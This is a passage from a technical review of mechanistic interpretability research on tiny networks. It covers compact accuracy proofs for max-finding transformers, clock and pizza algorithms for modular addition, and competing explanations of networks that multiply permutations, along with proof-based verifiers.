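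To find this out, C would have to multiply out the matrices, which is the computation it is meant to avoid. It can instead limit the size of each remainder separately. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any list of numbers, so four matrices in a row can't stretch a list by more than the product of their largest singular values. The largest singular values of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which limits the difference between two scores to about 43, or six steps. A cruder measure of size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives a limit of 2,732, or about 390 steps, which is too loose for C to rule out that a 0 gets more attention than a 63.

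These limits are so loose because they allow for all the errors pointing in the same direction. If every entry in the remainders were 1 or −1, each entry of the product would be a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each also 1 or −1. The sum would reach 32,768 if all the terms had the same sign, but it would typically be around 181 if the signs were random, because most of the terms would cancel. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the terms do cancel, and Gross and colleagues know of no short way to do this.

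The paper's best method, the "max row-diff trick", takes some of the structure into account. It puts an upper limit on the difference between two entries of a product by multiplying the size of each number in the first factor by the largest difference within the matching row of the second, then adding the results. For example, multiplying (2, −1) by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (5, 4) gives (1, −2), a difference of 3. The trick gives a limit of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is higher than the actual difference because the trick drops the minus sign, so the row differences add up instead of partly cancelling.

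Multiplying some of the matrices together before applying this trick lowers the limit on the attention error to 5.67, which is less than one step. Applying the trick to each matrix in turn, without multiplying any together, takes less computation but raises the limit to 97, or about 14 steps. This is the main difference between the proofs in the table with accuracy bounds of 67.5% and 31.6%.

Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and consider it the main obstacle to compact proofs. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up.

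The remainders in these networks do have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value of 1.85. The real errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is because a large maximum is usually further ahead of the runner-up, so removing the noise matters less in training. Still, 1.31 is much closer to the real value than any of the proved limits, which is the appeal of replacing worst-case bounds with estimates.

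### What carried over to other seeds

The argument Q applies to all 151 networks because it holds for any weights. The programs also worked well on the other networks, although Gross and colleagues designed them by studying only one. The cubic bound has a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across seeds. Bounds from proofs that need less computation vary more, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the sub-cubic proof and 8.0 for the same proof without the mean+diff trick.

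C still has to run again on each network's weights. The sub-cubic proof also needs a new list of gaps for each network, and the variant that gives the best bound differs between networks.

Some bounds could differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. The cubic proof uses only the multiplied-out tables, which stay the same when someone inserts a matrix M and its inverse between W_Q and W_K. But the proofs that need the least compute measure the remainders of W_Q and W_K separately, and M can make one larger and the other smaller. In principle, researchers could choose the M that gives the best bound.

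The proofs also work for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, with one set using a vocabulary of 128. For 20 numbers, brute force is infeasible, but the cubic proof takes only 2²⁹ operations. The bound falls from 95.3% to 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20. Some decline is expected because every token in an input has to pass its check. If 99% of tokens pass, an input with two other tokens has a 98% chance of counting as correct, compared with 83% for an input with 18.

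The similarity between seeds may not extend to other architectures, because a network with one attention head and no MLP layers has few ways to find a maximum. MLP layers add more ways, and they need a different kind of proof.

### Later work

Gross and colleagues had to design every program by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, on which Gross is a corresponding author, outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a stand-in network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers using one shared set of features. A method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

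The recipe limits the difference between the model and the crosscoder one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. If K is 5, it reaches 15.6. Errors compound in the same way in the QK table. This compounding helps explain why the method gives useful bounds for single layers but not for a whole language model.

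Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because ReLU can't process them separately. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. The penalty raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders still described the model almost as accurately.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. It starts from an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens get the most, and proves that the observation holds for every input within a set distance of that one. However, its method works on transformer blocks, which are more complicated than a single attention head.

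AI systems can now help write proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, largely autonomously, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Systems like this could probably complete the theorems that Gross and colleagues sketched, write arguments such as Q for new architectures and search for better programs. This would make compact proofs easier to find, but it would not in itself make them shorter. Checking a bound would still require running C on the weights.

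## Modular addition: different algorithms and one compressed layer

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers. Researchers have studied MLP layers most closely in small networks that do modular addition, which adds two whole numbers and wraps around at a fixed limit p. On a clock, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 50 + 20 = 11 because 70 − 59 = 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check any explanation on every input.

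### Numbers as angles

A common solution is to place the numbers around a circle. The network represents the number a as the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/59 and the frequency f is a whole number from 1 to 29. Each increase of 1 in a moves the point f/59 of the way around the circle. Adding 59 moves it f full turns, back to where it started, so the wrapping happens automatically.

At frequency 1, the numbers sit in their usual order. At frequency 12, adding 5 moves a number 60/59 of a turn around the circle, so the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 54. Much larger networks also use this kind of representation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that language models represent a number as a group of circles.

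The frequencies depend on the seed. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with p = 59 and found that most used three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Their main network uses 12, 18, 21 and 22. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the seed determines the frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The larger a frequency's share of the weights, the faster it grows, so one that starts slightly ahead, with well-matched input and output weights, soon dominates the neuron. The paper proves this for a simplified network that starts from small weights and squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU.

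### The clock algorithm

To add two numbers on a circle, a network can add their angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

sin(k(a + b)) = sin ka cos kb + cos ka sin kb

It then compares the result with each possible answer c:

score(c) = cos kc × cos(k(a + b)) + sin kc × sin(k(a + b))

This simplifies to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. Researchers call this method the clock algorithm.

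One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 12, the right answer scores 1, and the answers that are 5 too high or 5 too low score 0.994. Those two wrong answers score −0.987 at frequency 18, so adding the scores from both frequencies rules them out. With all four frequencies of Yip and colleagues' main network counted equally, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores above 1.9.

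Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in a transformer with p = 113. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The explanation also helped explain "grokking", a sudden jump in accuracy late in training. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the clock algorithm had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training removed what the network had memorized.

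*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which networks trained on heavily mislabelled data were 0.40% accurate. The angles in their weights were still mostly correct, and idealized networks built from those angles were 95.8% accurate. A network's accuracy can therefore be a very poor guide to the structure in its weights.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Attention makes this possible, because each token's share of attention multiplies what that token contributes. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer that always gives both numbers the same attention. It can only average the two points:

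(cos ka + cos kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2)

(sin ka + sin kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) × sin(k(a + b)/2)

The average lies inside the circle at the angle k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite if cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative. The MLP layer then doubles the angle. Opposite directions differ by half a turn, which doubling makes a full turn, so both cases give the same result. Comparing it with each possible answer gives

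score(c) = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because it works out which slice of the disc the average is in.

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. No two of the 59 points are exactly opposite, but at frequency 12, numbers that differ by 27 almost are. For 30 and 3, the factor is 0.027, which reduces the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer from 0.0057 to 0.00015. The factor is below 0.1 for about 7% of all pairs.

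Using several frequencies helps because each has different weak pairs. For the pair 30 and 3, the factor is 0.73 at frequency 18, 0.34 at frequency 21 and 0.98 at frequency 22.

However, the factor still raises the scores of certain wrong answers. He and colleagues calculated its effect in a network that uses all the frequencies and squares its inputs, which also squares the factor. The squared factor equals (1 + cos(k(a − b)))/2, and multiplying its second term by cos(k(a + b − c)) produces smaller peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. With p = 59 and a suitable scale, the right answer scores 28.5, these two each score 13.75 and all the others score −1. For 10 + 20, the two wrong answers with raised scores are 20 and 40.

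### When networks learn each algorithm

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the weakness by reducing their constant-attention network to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain values of a − b. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

They then trained networks that blend constant and ordinary attention. The attention rate sets the blend, from 0 (fully constant) to 1 (fully ordinary). They also varied the width from 32 to 512 and the number of layers from one to four.

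Two measures automatically sorted the networks by algorithm. "Distance irrelevance" is low when the right answer's score depends strongly on a − b, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. "Gradient symmetricity" is high when small changes to the two inputs' representations affect the scores in the same way. It was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other. The pizza algorithm has this symmetry because it starts by averaging the inputs, while the clock algorithm generally lacks it.

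One-layer networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width adds more capability to the MLP layer than to attention. Networks near the boundary may use clock at some frequencies and pizza at others. All of the networks in this comparison got every test sum right, so their accuracy could not show which algorithm they used.

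The comparison covers only networks with nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

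In the network, each frequency acts like a divisor. A neuron at frequency 12 is active when the answer lies on one stretch of the circle, which might include 50, 55, 1, 6 and 11. Neurons at other frequencies pick out other sets of numbers, and the answer is the number that fits best at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that this takes few frequencies. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies and its scores are sums of cosines, as in the clock algorithm. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

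m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. In experiments on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, replacing the neurons with sums of sine waves usually left the accuracy unchanged.

This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, and accept that these can include "very different pizza or clock circuits".

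Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the implementations are equivalent too. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons at one frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs formed the flat disc that comes from averaging two points, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm should have produced. They conclude that the clock algorithm, as first described, does not arise naturally in practice.

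Their statistics support a slightly weaker conclusion. For hundreds of networks, they recorded which pair of numbers activates each neuron most and measured how much the results differed between architectures. Constant and ordinary attention differed by only 0.03, while both differed by 0.17 or more from MLPs that receive the two numbers separately. But on Zhong and colleagues' gradient measure, constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.78, more than half the largest difference between any two architectures (1.35). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that ordinary attention does a little of the multiplication, so a few neurons receive a term that depends on a + b, as in the clock algorithm.

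Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how abstract the description is. "Choose the answer that fits best at every frequency" describes both clock and pizza networks. A description that includes the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| distinguishes them by how much their scores depend on it. The abstract description is more useful for comparing networks because it is shorter and holds for more seeds. A proof of accuracy must include the factor, because it affects the gap between the right answer's score and the others for each input pair.

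### 512 neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran an MLP layer on every input and established that it doubles an angle, but none of this explains how it does so. Yip and colleagues explain how, using the weights of a constant-attention network with 512 ReLU neurons.

Most of these neurons work mainly at one frequency. Neuron i has an input phase φᵢ, an angle that determines which sums activate it most, and an output phase, which determines which answers it favours. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is the same for every neuron at a given frequency and can be moved outside the ReLU. Without it, the neuron adds this amount to the score of answer c:

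wᵢ × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the neuron's strength. The product can be seen as the area of a rectangle whose width is wᵢ and whose height is the rest of the formula. The phases are spread around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ, for φ from −π to π

To calculate this area, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which equals

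cos 2θ cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(k(a + b − c))

The integral still covers one full turn. The sine term contributes nothing, because sin 2θ has opposite signs at θ and −θ while ReLU(cos θ) is the same at both. ReLU(cos θ) is also zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, which leaves

cos(k(a + b − c)) × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, for θ from −π/2 to π/2

Since cos θ cos 2θ = (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2, and the integrals of cos θ and cos 3θ over this range are 2 and −2/3, the remaining integral is 2/3. The total area is (2/3)cos(k(a + b − c)).

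If cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the input to every neuron changes sign. This has the same effect as adding π to φ, which adds a full turn to 2φ and leaves the area unchanged. Putting the factor back gives two thirds of the pizza score.

No single neuron doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) point out in an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, that many neurons together produce a continuous quantity, which goes against the idea of neurons as on-off switches that detect features.

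### Bounding the error without running the layer

A finite number of rectangles only approximates the area. To limit the error, Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The x/2 part integrates to zero over a full turn, so the whole area comes from the |x|/2 part. Experiments by He et al. with p = 23 support this. Replacing ReLU with |x| or x² after training left accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4%, about the same as guessing.

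Leaving out the ½, the curve for the |x| part is

h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| × cos(kc + 2φ)

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from φᵢ, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width w centred on φᵢ, the area between the curve and the top of the rectangle is at most w²/2. This bound is higher if φᵢ is off-centre, but it still depends only on the positions of φᵢ and the rectangle's edges.

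Adding these limits takes a few operations per neuron, so the computation grows linearly with the number of neurons. The total is a limit that applies to all a, b and c. A similar sum accounts for output phases that are not exactly 2φᵢ. As in Gross and colleagues' proofs, a short program reads the weights and returns a worst-case limit. By comparison, brute force on this layer takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 = 228 million multiplications.

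Because h repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues could combine the neurons from both halves of the circle into one half. This made the rectangles narrower and tightened the bound.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (brute force) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The values in both rows are relative to the average size of the exact integral. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1, so Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous.

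These bounds support the explanation but don't guarantee any level of accuracy. If a = b and all four frequencies count equally, the right answer scores about 2.1 points higher than the next-highest answer. The bounds allow an error of about 1.4 in each score, which is enough to reverse their order. They also leave out some smaller parts of the network, and Yip and colleagues list a complete bound on the scores as future work.

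### Why the bound is so loose

The proved bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, partly because they ignore cancellation. Where the curve rises across a rectangle, the rectangle is too high on one side and too low on the other. If the rise is a straight line and φᵢ is in the middle, the two errors cancel exactly. The bounds instead add their sizes, and also assume the steepest possible slope everywhere.

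The uneven spacing of the phases matters more. If 128 neurons, a quarter of the layer, had equal rectangles centred on their phases, the same method would give a bound of about 0.09. In the real network, the rectangles are too wide for the space between the phases in some parts of the circle and too narrow in others. Laying them end to end shifts many of them away from their phases, and the bound counts every shift as an error. In practice, too much width in one place partly makes up for too little in the next, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently. The proofs about the largest number had a similar problem with the attention scores, where most of the error cancels but nobody has a short proof that it does.

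### Results for 151 seeds

In 100 of Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed to match. Of the 100 networks, only 78 had output phases close to twice the input phases at every frequency, and only 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases.

The researchers calculated error bounds only for these 100 networks, which had 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of them (82%), the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median bound for these 295 was 0.40, which is 47% of the 0.85 from naively predicting zero and slightly better than the lowest bound for the main network. One integral thus explains the layer in most of the networks, but each proof requires that network's own phases and widths.

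### What the first explanation missed

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores and the pizza formula 86%, although this network should have pizza scores. When they counted only the |x| part of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The x/2 part therefore affected the scores, even though it integrates to zero in their explanation.

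The cause was a weaker, secondary frequency in the neurons' inputs, almost always twice the main one. Neurons at frequency 12, for example, also respond to frequency 24. The secondary phase is about 2φᵢ + π. Taken alone, and leaving out its strength, the secondary frequency adds the following to the score, where the integral again covers a full turn:

∫ ReLU(−cos(k(a − b)) cos 2θ) cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)) dθ = −(π/2) cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c))

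This time, the |x| part integrates to zero and the whole result comes from the x/2 part. That explains why the pizza formula fits so well when only the |x| part counts.

When two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the secondary frequency raises the right answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When a = b, it lowers the score. If the secondary term is a quarter as strong as the main one, the factor in front of cos(k(a + b − c)) rises from 0.03 to 0.28 for 30 and 3 at frequency 12, and falls from 1 to 0.75 for equal numbers. The factor then varies less than threefold between pairs, instead of nearly fortyfold, which brings the scores closer to those of the clock algorithm.

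Zhong and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They found that pizza circles come in pairs, one with twice the frequency of the other, and their formula for the doubled circle matches the secondary term apart from a constant. Because the three main circles alone gave an accuracy of 99.7%, they concluded that the doubled circles play no significant role in the network's predictions. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the network's answers, but a proof that those answers are correct depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. For nearly opposite pairs, much of that margin can come from the doubled circles.

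## Two rival explanations of networks that multiply permutations

Unlike adding two numbers, combining two rearrangements of objects usually gives a different result when the order is reversed. Two teams studied the same kind of small network that learns to combine rearrangements, and they explained it in different ways.

A permutation of five objects sends each object to one of five places, with one object per place. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another gives another permutation, and the order can matter. With three objects, for example, if y swaps 1 and 2 and x swaps 2 and 3, then doing y first sends 1 to 2 and then to 3, while doing x first leaves 1 where it is and y then sends it to 2. The product xy means "y first, then x".

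The 120 permutations form a group, which is a set of actions where any two combine into an action in the set, one does nothing, and each has an opposite that undoes it. The numbers on a clock also form a group under addition.

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and computes a score for each possible answer z. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons:

score(z) = bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

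Multiplying out the matrices gives each neuron three lists of 120 numbers, which are the values of l, r and u for every permutation. Explaining the network means finding the pattern in these lists. Networks trained on 40% of the 14,400 input pairs usually get almost all of the rest right.

### Matrices that multiply like permutations

A representation assigns a matrix to every action in a group, so that combining two actions corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Any permutation can be written as a series of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The sign representation, a simple example, assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1.

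In another example, three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation of the objects is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Placing five objects so that every pair is the same distance apart takes four dimensions, so each permutation becomes a 4 × 4 matrix. These matrices form the standard representation. Both it and the sign representation are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. The group of all 120 permutations of five objects has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of width 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

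Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and gives each answer z the score

trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If z is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(k(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

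In one network examined closely, a combination of the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this combination reduced the error by 70%. Seven neurons dealt only with the sign representation, 119 only with the standard one, and two were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched ρ(xy) in the standard representation made the network worse than random guessing.

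Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks with different random seeds. Networks most often used two representations, typically sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, but some used more. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones were rarer, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices, but they could not explain why the standard representation was much more common than the other four-dimensional one, since both have matrices of the same size. They concluded that networks learn circuits from a shared family, but that which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

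### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Sorting all the permutations by where they send 5 gives five sets of 24, called cosets of that subgroup. Sorting them by which object they send to place 1 also gives five cosets, of the subgroup that leaves 1 in place.

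One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy sends 5 to 1. The value of l(x) depends only on which object x sends to 1, and r(y) depends only on where y sends 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x), if x sends this object to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| r(y), if y sends 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If y sends 5 to 2 and x sends 2 to 1, then xy sends 5 to 1, and the neuron's input is 2 − 2 = 0. If x leaves 1 in place instead, the input is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron switches on and lowers the scores of all 24 answers that send 5 to 1. When the input is negative, the neuron stays off even though the two don't match, so a second neuron with opposite signs covers those cases. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of an object and a place single out one permutation.

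To check this explanation, Stander and colleagues compared how much each neuron's input varied within cosets with how much it varied overall. In these networks and 100 others trained on permutations of six objects, the inputs of more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

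Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the multiplication of signs. They also argued that the traces don't favour Chughtai and colleagues' explanation. The number of these cosets that contain both xy and z is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, which is the trace plus 1. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the scores that matrix multiplication predicts.

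### Five points that the group permutes

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' explanation allowed values that would not work. For example, replacing 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 with 4, 0.02, 0.01, 0, −4 still gives zero for every match, but several mismatches give values so close to zero that the neuron barely responds to them.

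Wu and colleagues' explanation uses the five equally spaced points b₁ to b₅ of the standard representation, which every permutation moves among themselves. The neurons also share a direction a. Apart from scale, the neuron for object i and place j has

l(x) = bⱼ · ρ(x)a

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)bᵢ

u(z) = −bⱼ · ρ(z)bᵢ

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Each point has a value, its position along a. The first formula gives the value of the object that x sends to j, and the second gives minus the value of the place to which y sends i. With values of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is exactly the neuron in the table. The third formula gives −0.8 if z sends i to j and 0.2 otherwise.

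The lists are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and they combine entries from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a list has both properties exactly when it comes from projecting a set of vectors that the group permutes. They also found such sets in other networks. The vectors formed a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects and an icosahedron for the 60 even permutations of five objects.

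Looking at the 25 neurons together explains why the right answer wins. For any x and y, their inputs are all the differences between one of the five values and another, including each value minus itself, and only the order changes. The positive differences add up to 40, so if every output weight were 0.2, every answer would score 8. But each answer has a weight of −0.8 at five neurons, one for each object and the place where that answer sends it, so its score is 8 minus the total output of those five neurons.

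The right answer keeps its 8 points because all five inputs are zero. For any other answer, the five inputs add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points. The smallest loss is 2, so the runner-up scores 6.

This holds for every x and y. Changing the inputs only changes which wrong answer gets which score, so running such a network on one input pair is enough to find its lead on all 14,400 pairs.

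The scores are not exactly the traces that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. All ten answers with two objects swapped have the same trace, but here their scores range from 6 to 0, depending on how far apart the two values are. This may be partly why the traces left about 15% of the variation unexplained.

The explanation also suggests why some representations are more common. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors. The standard representation needs at least 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other four-dimensional one needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation needs at least 20 vectors and 400 neurons, far more than the 128 available. But the number of neurons can't be the only factor, because one of the five-dimensional representations needs only 36, yet Chughtai and colleagues found it about as often as the four-dimensional one that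 needs 100.

### A verifier that takes an explanation as a hint

Gross and colleagues built their explanation of the largest-number networks into the programs that checked those networks. Wu and colleagues' verifier instead takes an explanation as input, along with the network's weights. This explanation, or hint, assigns each neuron a representation and the vectors that neuron uses.

The verifier first checks that the group permutes the vectors in the hint, and that neurons in the same circuit share a direction and have equal total strength for each pair of vectors. It then builds an idealized network that follows the hint exactly, and runs it once to find how far the right answer leads. Finally, for each input pair, it calculates how much the differences between the real and idealized weights could reduce this lead. If the lead is 2 and the differences can reduce it by at most 1.5, the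 real network must be right on that pair. The proved accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass this test.

Like Gross and colleagues' programs, the verifier is sound, meaning even a false explanation can't raise the bound above the true accuracy. If a hint describes the network badly, the idealized network differs too much from the real one, and fewer input pairs pass.

Brute force runs the network on every input pair, which takes about 128 × 120³ = 221 million multiplications for the final layer. The verifier still computes the hidden layer for every pair, but instead of calculating all 120 scores each time, it uses the overall size of the differences in the weights to bound how far any score could be off. The time for its slowest step therefore grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force.

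These times don't include the search for the hint. Wu and colleagues automated this search, ran it several times for each network and kept the hint that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because every hint gives a valid bound.

### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with different random starting weights. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%. The accuracy bound from the new explanation averaged 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

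The bounds cluster this way because the idealized network has the same lead on every input pair. With a lead of 2, every pair passes if the possible error ranges from 1.2 to 1.5, and none pass if it ranges from 2.3 to 2.8. A bound near 50% would require the errors to fall on both sides of the lead.

The researchers inspected the weights and found that 45 of the networks did not fit the explanation. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the networks that didn't fit contributed almost nothing to the overall average.

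These 45 networks differed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the neurons of a circuit didn't share one direction a, so their values didn't match and the lead could vary between input pairs. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher error, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with fewer terms, much as Yip and colleagues' neurons approximate an integral.

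The explanation fits other groups less well. It failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. The researchers also tried to use it to set a limit on the networks' average error, which depends on how confident they are as well as whether they are right, but got no useful result.

### Why the coset explanation proved nothing

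Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset explanation. It replaces each neuron's input weights with their averages over cosets and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. In the idealized networks, the right answer scored highest, but the possible error was always larger than its margin, so the lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network.

Stander and colleagues' explanation doesn't mention the bias, although it is large in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without a bias for this test, but the bounds were still 0%. They acknowledge that their verifier may have given looser bounds than necessary. Someone else might get a better bound from the same explanation, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

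A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, if proving it takes less computation than brute force. The verifier can prove an accuracy near 100% only if the idealized network's scores are close to the real ones on nearly every input pair. Even a bound of 0% can be useful as a warning. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking neurons one at a time would not have revealed that 45 of the networks worked differently. Wu and colleagues discovered this when they tried and failed to prove those networks' accuracy.

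### Tests that a false explanation also passes

Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with interventions, in which they changed part of the network and checked whether its accuracy responded as predicted. For example, reversing the signs of both l and r should leave a neuron's input at zero for a match, but reversing only one should not.

Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only zero. The coset explanation therefore cannot apply to these networks, but they responded in the same way:

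| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
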